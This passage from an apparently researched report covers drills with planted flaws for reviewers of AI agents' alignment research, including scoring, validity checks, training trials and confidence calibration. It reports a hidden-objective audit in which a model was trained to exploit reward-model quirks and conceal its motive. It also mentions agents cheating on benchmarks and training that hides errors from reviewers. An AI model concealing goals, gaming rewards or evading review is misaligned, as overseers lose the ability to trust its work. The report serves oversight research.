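The gates rely on models, which may be wrong about what counts as a flaw, so Ebadian and colleagues had people check 210 items. The checkers were 83 people with graduate training in machine learning and nine experts who had finished or nearly finished a doctorate. Each item went to one person, who saw the two proposals side by side with the differences highlighted and chose the sounder one. The page then revealed the planted flaw, and the checker labelled the item valid if the flaw was real and mattered, and otherwise ambiguous or invalid.

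The checkers called 166 of the 210 items valid, or 79%. The sample over-represented items that the best models had got wrong, and these were more often faulty. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. For most of the rejected items, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off, and doubted that it made the experiment clearly worse.

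Before the reveal, the checkers had picked the original proposal in 59% of cases. The study did not measure unaided human skill, so this figure does not show that people do worse than the models. The checkers knew that somebody had tampered with one proposal in each pair and could see exactly where the two differed, which no ordinary reviewer can. But the sample was unusually hard, and the first choice served mainly to make the checkers engage with the designs before judging the flaw.

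The reveal may also have raised the validity figure somewhat. The checker accepted the planted flaw as valid in 46 of the 73 items where they had preferred the tampered version. In some of these cases the checker had probably missed a real flaw and admitted it, but in others they may have deferred to an official explanation. Having a second expert defend the tampered version would be a stricter check.

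Other projects report similar rates. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 33 of 40 planted errors valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), people checked 59 errors from each of two models and accepted 90% from one and 97% from the other. An organiser who relies on models to plant flaws should therefore expect between one in thirty and one in six to be disputed.

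Planted flaws that are not really flaws can distort a reviewer's score. Suppose a drill has twenty planted flaws, three of which are not real, and a reviewer flags twelve of the others and rightly passes those three. The detection rate under the answer key is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but the true rate is 12 out of 17, or 71%. A reviewer who is also there to learn would learn from the key to object to three sound designs. The organiser should let reviewers contest the key after the reveal and remove any items they successfully contest.

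The difficulty grows on fuzzy tasks, because a strict validity check tends to remove items on which competent checkers disagree. The drill would then be reliable but would omit some of the flaws that matter most to a safety assessment. An organiser could instead keep these items and compare reviewers' reasons with those of several experts, without treating any one verdict as correct.

### Collecting verdicts and reasons

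Ebadian and colleagues showed each model every pair twice, reversing the order of the proposals the second time, and gave credit only if the model chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well, but it declined some items, for which the study used Opus 5's answers instead. The order strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single presentations but chose it both times in only 43% of pairs.

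A reviewer in a laboratory sees one result, without an unflawed version to compare it with. Every model did worse when it rated each proposal separately, on a scale of 0 to 100, than when it saw both versions together. An item counted as correct if the original got the higher average rating, so guessing would score 50%. Opus 5 was again best, at 68.8%. The fair comparison is with the models' accuracy on single presentations of a pair, which was 86% to 88% for the strongest, and the drop ranged from 4 to 19 percentage points across models. Even the lower scores overstate how well the models would do as reviewers, because the scoring still compares two ratings, while a reviewer has to decide whether a single rating of 64 means accept or reject. A drill for people should therefore show items singly, and no reviewer should see both versions of the same experiment.

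Telling reviewers about the flaw in advance also changes the task. On a harder subset of 896 pairs, models did better when they were told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when they were told the type of flaw. Reviewers instructed to "find the data leakage in this paper" practise searching for a known problem, but reviewing an agent's paper at work also requires noticing that there is a problem.

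Written reasons are worth collecting because a verdict can be right by accident. For example, a reviewer might reject the flawed lying experiment because the sample looks small, without noticing the planted flaw, which is that the comparison model got a quarter of the training. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scores verdicts and reasons separately. Its dataset contains sound and flawed answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, and experts marked where the flawed ones went wrong. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged whether an answer was flawed about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but it was worse at saying what the flaw was.

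Both models and experts did worst at explaining the flaw in arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program for the wrong reason. Experts scored 26% at identifying the flaw, and the best model scored 40%. Recchia and colleagues caution that some of these items may be inherently ambiguous, given how little the experts agreed. Such arguments are still relevant to safety work, where a reviewer who already believes the conclusion may not examine the reasoning closely.

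Scoring written reasons requires a rule for when a reason matches the planted flaw. Ebadian and colleagues used a strict rule to check whether models that chose correctly in only one order had been lucky. An explanation counted as exact only if it named the altered element, the change made to it and how the change does harm. 85.5% of the explanations met this standard, so most of the correct choices were not luck. When the models chose wrongly, they often noticed the altered detail but excused it as standard practice, or mistook a more specific description for a more rigorous one. A written reason lets the organiser distinguish a reviewer who overlooked the flaw from one who noticed it but accepted it.

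Items without planted flaws need checking too, since a published paper may contain real errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, made four copies of each of 30 recent papers, one clean and three with about four planted errors each. When an AI reviewer objected to something in a clean copy, they checked whether the objection was valid. They used code and computer algebra for objections about numbers and mathematics, and panels of models for the rest. They then classified each objection as a confirmed issue, a false alarm or ambiguous. Without this check, the reviewer that found the most real errors could have the highest false alarm rate.

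Zubeldia and colleagues also planted errors at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error is a second decimal that differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. An organiser can learn more from the detection rate at each level than from a single overall rate. A reviewer who misses blatant errors is probably skimming, while one who misses only subtle errors may need practice, if trials of trained reviewers show that practice helps.

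### From proposals to whole papers and models

Xi and colleagues planted errors in full conference papers, which are harder to search than a thousand-word proposal with one flaw. They had a model list the main claims of each of 623 machine-learning papers and then, for each claim, write an error that would undermine it. One error could change several passages, to keep the paper consistent. They then discarded any error that the same model could find when it read the altered paper afresh. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 468 passed all the filters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025, of which 1,287 passed. The final set has 713 papers with one error each.

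Each model could return up to ten suspicious passages per paper, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, locating the planted error in 39.1% of papers when all its passages counted and in 9% when only the top one did. The extra detections take more of reviewers' time because someone has to check each passage. GPT-5 typically listed about nine passages, most of which must have pointed to something other than the planted error. Xi and colleagues did not assess whether those other objections were sound, and they included no untouched papers, so FLAWS gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate.

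A reviewer may also need to examine a trained model rather than a paper about it. In a drill described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team secretly gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the undesirable goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The team wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in any recipe, and trained the model on these documents. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the preferences and conceal why. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired the general goal and not just 47 habits. This test served the same purpose as the validity check in Tampered ML.

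Four other teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. After a period of open exploration, they were told about one of its odd behaviours and had to explain the cause and list the other behaviours it produced. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, did not. One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes, using a tool that shows which concepts are active inside a model.

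Those documents also made the planted goal easier to find. An ordinary text search for AI models with worrying behaviour would have found them just as well, and a model that picked up a bad goal by accident may have no documents describing it. One of the Anthropic researchers agreed in an online discussion that the documents were plausibly important for all the auditing techniques. The teams also had no sound model to examine, so the game could not test whether they would have wrongly reported a flaw in one. Three successes in four attempts at one planted goal are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The game is more useful as a template for drills in which reviewers run experiments, a skill that written items cannot test.

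### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a reviewer judges 20 items with a planted flaw and 20 sound ones, and flags 12 of the flawed items and 4 of the sound ones. The detection rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 20%. Either rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who flags everything detects every flaw. The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two.

The idea is that each item arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from item to item along a bell curve. Flawed items have a curve of the same shape, shifted upwards, and d′ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. To calculate it, one uses z(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it:

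d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.6) − z(0.2) ≈ 0.25 + 0.84 ≈ 1.1

A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0, whatever share of the items they flag. A reviewer who detects 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 40% of the sound items also has a d′ of 1.1. The two reviewers are equally good at telling flawed work from sound, but the second flags more readily. A laboratory might prefer the readier one for a result on which a safety assessment depends and the more cautious one for routine work, and it can ask either to adjust. Raising d′ itself requires better reviewing. (If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so scorers usually adjust the counts by half an item.)

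The same model shows why scores from pairs are so high. If the reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 saw a flawed and a sound item together and picked the more suspicious one, they would be right about 78% of the time. The difference between that figure and a 60% detection rate is not evidence that the reviewer has improved.

A drill also makes a reviewer's flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary work, because organisers plant far more flaws than most research contains. The table shows the results for a thousand items checked by the same reviewer, with a 60% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate.

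| Share of items with a flaw | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that a passed item is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 100 | 75% | 33% |
| 20% | 120 | 160 | 43% | 11% |
| 5% | 30 | 190 | 14% | 3% |

If one item in twenty is flawed, a reviewer who catches 60% of flaws and flags 20% of sound items will be wrong in about six flags out of seven. Researchers who get such flags will soon stop taking them seriously. Catching every flaw would raise the share of correct flags to only 21%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 61%. Drills for work with few flaws should therefore weight false alarms heavily.

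How often agents' work is flawed depends on the type of task. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts on tasks with a benchmark, whereas both of the open-ended papers that Kirgis and colleagues obtained from agents failed. A drill with flaws in half its items may therefore be realistic for open-ended papers but not for benchmark runs. Some organisers will want a high share of flaws anyway, because a reviewer who sees one flaw in twenty items gets little practice. Those organisers should tell reviewers that the share at work is lower. They should also collect reviewers' stated confidence and score it separately.

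Small drills leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer detects 12 of 20 flaws, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 39% and 78%. The 95% interval for d′ runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.9, so the reviewer could be barely better than chance or very good. An experimenter would need roughly a hundred flawed items per group to have an 80% chance of clearly distinguishing a group that detects 60% of flaws from one that detects 40%. With an equal number of sound items and ten hours per review, each group would need 2,000 hours, a full working year for one person. Comparing part-timers, dedicated auditors and researchers on rotation would take three such years. Using short proposals that take half an hour each to review would reduce this to 100 hours per group, but the comparison would then cover only what a reviewer can catch by reading.

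### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted flaws can also help a team estimate how many real ones its reviewers have missed. The team hides planted flaws in a batch of new research and sends the batch for review as usual. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is about 60%. Suppose they also find 9 real flaws. If they find real flaws at the same rate, those 9 are 60% of the total:

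real flaws in the batch ≈ 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

About 6 real flaws therefore remain undetected. The detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the number remaining could be anywhere from about 3 to 14. Somebody also has to confirm the 9 discoveries. If three were false alarms, the estimate falls to 10 real flaws, of which 4 remain. The team must also keep a register of the flaws it planted and remove them all afterwards, or they could corrupt a safety assessment.

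The method underestimates how many flaws remain if planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the real ones. If they found 9 real flaws, there are about 30 in total and 21 remain, but the 60% rate would give an estimate of only 6 remaining. An organiser who keeps only the hardest planted flaws risks overestimating what remains.

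Bowkis and colleagues' argument about optimisation pressure suggests that planted flaws in AI-generated alignment research will be easier to catch than the real ones. In the earlier example, training left 25 errors in the agent's work, and reviewers could see only 5 of them. Reviewers who catch 60% of the visible errors find 3, so the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 errors in all, with 2 remaining, when 22 actually remain. The estimate of remaining errors would be lowest when training had hidden the most errors.

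A partial remedy is to use real errors by agents. In the main medical part of FindTheFlaws, models produced all the wrong answers unprompted, and clinicians then marked what was wrong. For alignment research, an organiser could collect agents' results that later experiments overturned, along with cheating that monitors have exposed, and mix them with the planted flaws in drills. If reviewers catch real and planted flaws at similar rates, the estimate of remaining flaws becomes more credible. But the collection can include only errors that somebody found, so it is still a biased sample of the errors that agents make.

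## Whether practice on planted flaws makes reviewers better

A laboratory that spends hundreds of hours on drills will want them to improve its reviewers as well as measure them. The most direct evidence on whether drills do improve reviewers comes from medical journals, whose editors have planted errors in manuscripts since at least the 1990s. Like the part-timers on the hypothetical team of ten, journal reviewers are working researchers who fit reviews around other duties. But they read finished papers by human authors, mostly about clinical trials, and they don't rerun anything, so the results apply mainly to errors that a reviewer can catch by reading.

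### How many planted errors journal reviewers find

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug and put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, these reviewers found about a third of the major errors. 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, a later study of medical reviewers.

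Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) got a similar result at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The trial tested whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote the paper, or if they have to sign their reports, and neither made a difference. It did not test whether training helps.

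These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. One reviewer later wrote in Times Higher Education that he had told the journal the paper was beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. His review gave an editor enough to reject the paper, but the experimenters' count had him missing most of the errors. Stopping early can't explain every miss, though. In Baxt's test, the reviewers who recommended acceptance found only 17% of the major errors, and they clearly hadn't stopped because they had seen enough to condemn the paper. A drill can largely avoid this undercounting by planting one flaw per item, as Ebadian and colleagues did in their experiment proposals.

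Reviewers also examine some results more closely than others. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the science editors' association EASE, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a manuscript. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, which were identical. In alignment research, the welcome result might be a training method that works or a test that finds no sign of scheming. If alignment reviewers share this bias, they check results that make a model look safe less carefully than other results. An organiser could test for it by planting the same flaw in two versions of a paper, one with a welcome conclusion and one with an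 unwelcome conclusion, and giving each version to different reviewers.

### What a day of training achieved

In the main trial of reviewer training, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly divided about 600 *BMJ* reviewers into three groups. Everyone first reviewed a published clinical trial to which the experimenters had added nine major and five minor errors. One group then attended a one-day workshop on what the journal's editors want and how to appraise randomised trials. Another group received the same material as a self-study package, and a control group received no training. Two to three months after the training, all three groups got a second paper with planted errors, and about six months later they got a third.

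Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The table shows what happened next.

| | No training | Self-study package | One-day workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Reviewers recommending rejection of the second paper | 76% | 84% for the workshop, 92% for self-study | See left |

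On the second paper, the self-study group found on average one more major error than the control group (95% interval 0.65 to 1.37), a gain of about 11 percentage points. On the third paper, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant after adjustment, and Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight impact. The averages suggest that the benefit shrank, with about two-thirds of the self-study group's lead and just over half of the workshop group's remaining, although people often cite the trial as evidence that the benefit disappeared.

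A 2023 review by Hesselberg and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, supports this reading. The review, summarised in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covers ten randomised trials, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial of 418 reviewers, those with training found 3.25 of nine errors on average and the others found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.90). The figures closely match Schroter and colleagues' third paper, so they probably describe the same reviewers months after their training. If so, the two trained groups combined still had a lead that chance is unlikely to explain. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty and concludes overall that training may bring little or no improvement.

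A bigger doubt is whether the training also increased false alarms. Trained reviewers recommended rejection more often, which was right because every test paper was bad, but the trial did not measure unfounded objections. Training that only made reviewers harsher would also have raised their detection rate, without improving d′, the measure of how well they tell flawed work from sound.

The reviewers were also better at detecting some errors than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a further analysis of the trial. The error reviewers detected most often was biased randomisation, meaning an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss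 errors about the context of the study. Randomisation is among the first things a course on clinical trials teaches, whereas judging context takes knowledge from outside the paper. A short course for alignment reviewers might plausibly have the same limits, and help them more with spotting unfair comparisons than with spotting a test that doesn't measure what its title implies.

Even a slight benefit could justify a day of training. Suppose the team of ten does 400 reviews a year, 160 of the results they review contain a flaw, and reviewers catch 30% of those flawed results, or 48. If training raises the rate by six percentage points, as in Cochrane's figures, they catch about ten more. Training all ten researchers for a day takes 80 hours, the time needed for eight reviews, in which they would have caught about one flaw. Training two dedicated auditors takes 16 hours. This estimate assumes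 that the gain lasts all year and that training causes no extra false alarms. No one has shown either.

Voluntary training may also miss the people who need it most. Fewer than half of the *BMJ* reviewers Schroter and colleagues assessed joined the trial, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). A laboratory can more easily require two auditors to attend a drill as part of their job than get ten busy researchers to come back every month.

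### Longer courses and fuller feedback

One day may be too short to teach a difficult skill. Schroter and colleagues say much the same, and call for tests of training that falls between a workshop and a postgraduate course. They also cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews. This suggests that longer training may help, but people who choose it may already have been more careful readers.

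Other short interventions have done no better. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998), a study at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, compared reviewers who chose to attend a four-hour workshop with similar reviewers who did not, and found no effect on editors' ratings of their reviews. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012), Debra Houry, Green and Callaham paired new reviewers at the same journal with experienced ones for their first three reviews. The mentored reviewers' later reviews were no better than those of new reviewers without a mentor. Reminders have not clearly helped either. In the two trials in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, researchers emailed reviewers the ten most important and most poorly reported items from a checklist. Cochrane estimates that reminders of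 this kind raise the percentage of items that papers report adequately by two points, with an interval from minus two to six.

*Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* describes two randomised trials by Michael Callaham and colleagues. They gave some reviewers written feedback from editors, while the control group received only the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter. They found no improvement in either trial. In the smaller one, 35 reviewers supplied enough data, and the average rating on a five-point scale rose by 0.16 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the feedback group. They had designed that trial to detect a change of a full point, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

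The feedback in these trials also lacked detail. A reviewer can't tell from a rating of three out of five which error they missed. In a drill, the organiser can show them the flawed sentence, explain why it undermines the result and compare that explanation with their review. Cochrane's list of interventions includes workshops, mentoring, videos, checklists and written feedback, but no long series of drills in which reviewers learn which flaws they missed and then try again on new material. The trials are therefore only weak evidence against such drills, and they provide no evidence for them.

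Longer courses now exist, with more promising results. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, followed 80 doctoral students in Berlin through an 18-week course. The students had 12 hours of lectures and homework, then spent 12 hours in small groups with an experienced mentor, reviewing papers under consideration at the *BMJ*. Each student also reviewed one paper alone before the course and another afterwards. Two editors, who did not know which review came first, gave the later reviews an average of 3.83 out of 5, 0.36 points higher than the earlier ones. Of the 78 students who finished, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse.

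The gain is not obviously larger than the gain from one day of training. Schroter and colleagues' self-study group scored 0.29 points above the control group on a related scale, but that lead faded. Rohmann and colleagues had no control group, planted no errors and did not retest the students later. They describe the improvement as editorially significant. The median score rose by 0.5 points, but the average rise was just under the 0.4-point threshold used in earlier research. The students' confidence in their own reviewing rose much more, from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5. Before the course, students who had done more reviews did not write better ones. This may mean that people learn little from experience without feedback, but few of the students had done more than three reviews.

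Editors' ratings are a doubtful measure of how well reviewers find errors. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues found that people judging reviews at the 2022 NeurIPS conference gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding substance. The median review by the Berlin students grew from 666 to 784 words during the course. The extra words may have contained better criticism, but the ratings alone are not enough to show that.

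Two other programmes had similar results to the Berlin course. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55 early-career neurologists wrote better reviews and felt more confident after completing two mentored reviews, though this study also had no control group. Chauvin (2019) gave early-career researchers training and an online checklist, and they detected more inadequate reporting in clinical trials than the journals' usual reviewers did. This result is unusually relevant because the researchers found real flaws in real manuscripts. But they used the checklist while reviewing, so it may have helped more than the training did.

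*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of feedback on a much larger scale, at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model commented on reviews that were vague, mistaken or unprofessional, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. This shows that many reviewers will respond to specific criticism of a review they have just written. The trial did not involve planted errors, and it was not designed to test whether reviewers did better on their next paper without help.

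It is therefore still unclear whether better training would work. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, a 2023 paper, proposes longer training programmes and test manuscripts to measure how accurately reviewers identify faults in methods and analysis. A safety team that ran drills regularly and kept the scores could supply some of the missing evidence.

### Planted cases in daily work

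Airport screeners already get this kind of regular practice. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Within seconds of the screener's decision, a message shows whether they caught or missed the artificial threat. After a catch, the screener checks the bag again for real threats. Supervisors also get a detection rate from ordinary shifts.

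In *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners*, Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter (2007) found that screeners detected more projected threats at work after practising on a computer. The results of the journal trials were less encouraging, but the tasks are very different. A screener can look at more bags in one shift than an auditor reviews results in a year, and nobody disputes whether a planted object is a gun, as they might dispute whether a planted flaw in research is really a flaw.

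Planted threats may also help because, in many kinds of search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures loosely modelled on X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

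Experts show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. A reviewer who scores well in a drill with many flaws may miss a larger share of them in real work if flaws are rare there.

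*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) examines why people miss more targets when targets are rare, and how to prevent it. Rarity made people less willing to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback helped. Afterwards, people kept to a better threshold for reporting targets for a while, even though targets were rare again and feedback had stopped.

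If a burst of planted flaws only lowers the reviewer's threshold for flagging a problem, it will increase both detections and false alarms without changing the reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound work (d′).

Bursts would at least take less review time than a constant supply of planted flaws. Suppose 5% of the team's 400 results a year contain a flaw. Raising the share to 20% would require 75 extra flawed items. At ten hours each, reviewing them would take 750 hours, almost a fifth of the team's review time. A monthly session with a few short proposals would take far less. However, the idea that these sessions would help is an inference from searches that last seconds or minutes. Reviewers who spend a day on one result may not relax in the same way, and flaws may be too common in open-ended papers by current agents for rarity to matter.

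Forensic laboratories have shown that planted cases can pass for real ones in slower expert work. In blind proficiency testing, a laboratory's quality staff prepare evidence with a known answer and submit it as an ordinary case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) describes such a programme for drugs, firearms, fingerprints and other evidence at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Between 2015 and 2018 the centre submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

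The disguise matters because people may try harder when they know they are being tested. Hugh Hansen, Samuel Caudill and Joe Boone sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories and concluded in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985) that laboratories take more care with samples they know are tests. Godlee's trial gives some reason to expect a smaller effect among reviewers. One of its five groups did not know it was in a study, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found.

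Neither forensic study measured whether blind tests make analysts better. The studies support using planted cases to measure performance, and a safety team could do that even if its reviewers learned nothing from the drills. Disguising a planted result would take some effort because it needs matching code and logs. A reviewer who can question the agent that supposedly produced the result may quickly discover that it was planted.

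### Whether the skill carries over to real flaws

Training can improve people's scores on familiar material without giving them a general skill. In *Specific-Token Effects in Screening Tasks*, J. David Smith and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search complex images for members of certain categories. The volunteers improved when targets repeated, but their accuracy dropped when new members of the same categories appeared, because they had learned particular objects more than the category. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen the same shortened training run in five drills may have learned to recognize that example more than the general flaw.

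The *BMJ* trial shows some transfer, because the trained reviewers found more errors in papers they had not seen before. But the training taught them to appraise randomised trials, and all the test papers were randomised trials. Chauvin's result goes further because it covers flaws that authors had left in real papers, though these were reporting gaps that could be listed in advance on a checklist. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which ordinary peer reviewers found only a fifth of such gaps in a set of randomised trials. Neither the *BMJ* trial nor Chauvin's study tested whether practice also helps reviewers find flaws in reasoning, which no checklist describes.

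Errors by AI agents differ even more from the flaws planted in the journal trials, particularly errors that a person would not make. No organiser would have thought to plant a file name that gives away a test before anyone had seen an agent make that mistake. Practice may still teach useful habits, such as opening the logs and asking what else could explain a result. It could also teach reviewers to look only for the eight kinds of flaw in the drill. Both are guesses, and the journal trials cannot show which is right.

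A safety team could test this by leaving some types of flaw out of the training. It might train one group of reviewers on six of the eight types that Ebadian and colleagues planted, while another group spends the same hours on ordinary reviews. Both groups would then judge new items, some with planted flaws of all eight types, some with real errors made by agents, and some with no flaws. If the trained group did better only on the six types it had practised, the training would have taught it little beyond those types. If it also did better on the real errors, without raising more false alarms, the team would have good reason to continue the training.

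The test would have to be large. Each group would need to judge about 390 flawed items for an 80% chance of picking up a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 60%. Picking up a rise from 30% to 36%, about what the *BMJ* training achieved, would take roughly 960 flawed items per group. If each group also judged as many sound items, at half an hour per item, it would need 960 hours. Real errors by agents would be harder to obtain than the reviewers' time, since even Chen and colleagues' large study yielded only a few dozen known cases of cheating.

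## How feedback on confidence works

Two reviewers may both pass a result even though one is 95% sure it is sound and the other only 60%. A team that has time for only a few second reviews should choose the results the first reviewer was least sure about. If a reviewer says 95% every time, the team can't use those ratings to decide which results to review again.

A reviewer's stated confidence also affects how much weight a result carries in an overall safety assessment. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and that an agent's experiment, if sound, would lower this to 2%. If the experiment is flawed, it provides no evidence and the chance stays at 20%. If the reviewer is 95% sure that the experiment is sound, the team's estimate becomes 0.95 × 2% plus 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. But if only 70% of the results that this reviewer rates at 95% are sound, the estimate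 should be 7.4%. The team would underestimate the chance of scheming by more than half, even though the reviewer's verdict was probably right.

### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure of stated confidence is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For each item, the scorer takes the reviewer's stated probability of being right, subtracts 1 if the reviewer was right or 0 if wrong, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all items, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

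Suppose a reviewer says "90% sure" on ten items and is right on seven. Each correct answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Saying 70% each time would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. The overconfident reviewer did no better than someone who claims to know nothing and says 50% on every item, which also scores 0.25.

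Reviewers can't improve their expected score by shading their answers. If a reviewer's real chance of being right is q and the reviewer states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the reviewer says, and the first is smallest when p equals q. In the example, overstating 70% as 90% worsens the score by (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04, which is the difference between the two scores.

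Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Take 100 results, 20 of them flawed, and ask for the probability that each one is flawed. A reviewer who knows the overall rate can answer "20%" every time without reading anything. The answers are perfectly calibrated, and they are useless for deciding which results to check again. The Brier score can be split to show this:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

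Calibration error is the average squared gap between the reviewer's stated probability of a flaw and the actual flaw rate among items given that probability. Resolution, or discrimination, is how far the reviewer separated the items into groups with different flaw rates. Variability depends only on the share of flawed items, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table compares three reviewers of the same 100 results. The second and third pick out the same 20 results as suspicious, and 12 of those are flawed. Of the other 80, 8 are flawed.

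| Reviewer | Stated chance of a flaw | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the average | 20% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Sorts well and is calibrated | 60% for 20, 10% for 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Sorts well but is always certain | 100% for 20, 0% for 80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The reviewer who is always certain gets the same total as the one who read nothing, but is far more useful. A manager who has seen the certain reviewer's record can read "100%" as 60% and "0%" as 10%, and get the same information the calibrated reviewer provides. No such adjustment helps with the reviewer who read nothing. A team should therefore look at both components, and worry more about poor resolution because it is harder to fix.

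Professionals' work can be scored this way. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured the discrimination and calibration of more than 1,500 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made over about six years, and found that both were high.

### How wrong stated confidence can be

Quick judgements by experts can be much worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners gave over 60,000 probabilities for statements about world affairs. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Those answers alone would have a Brier score of about 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If they had made every judgement with less certainty, 96% of the officials would have scored better.

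The officials were also readier to believe false statements than to disbelieve true ones. Statements they put at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, while the gap at the high end of the scale was 33 points. If reviewers have the same bias, they will be too ready to believe an agent's claim that its method worked. But the officials answered the survey in minutes, and a reviewer who spends ten hours on a result may do better.

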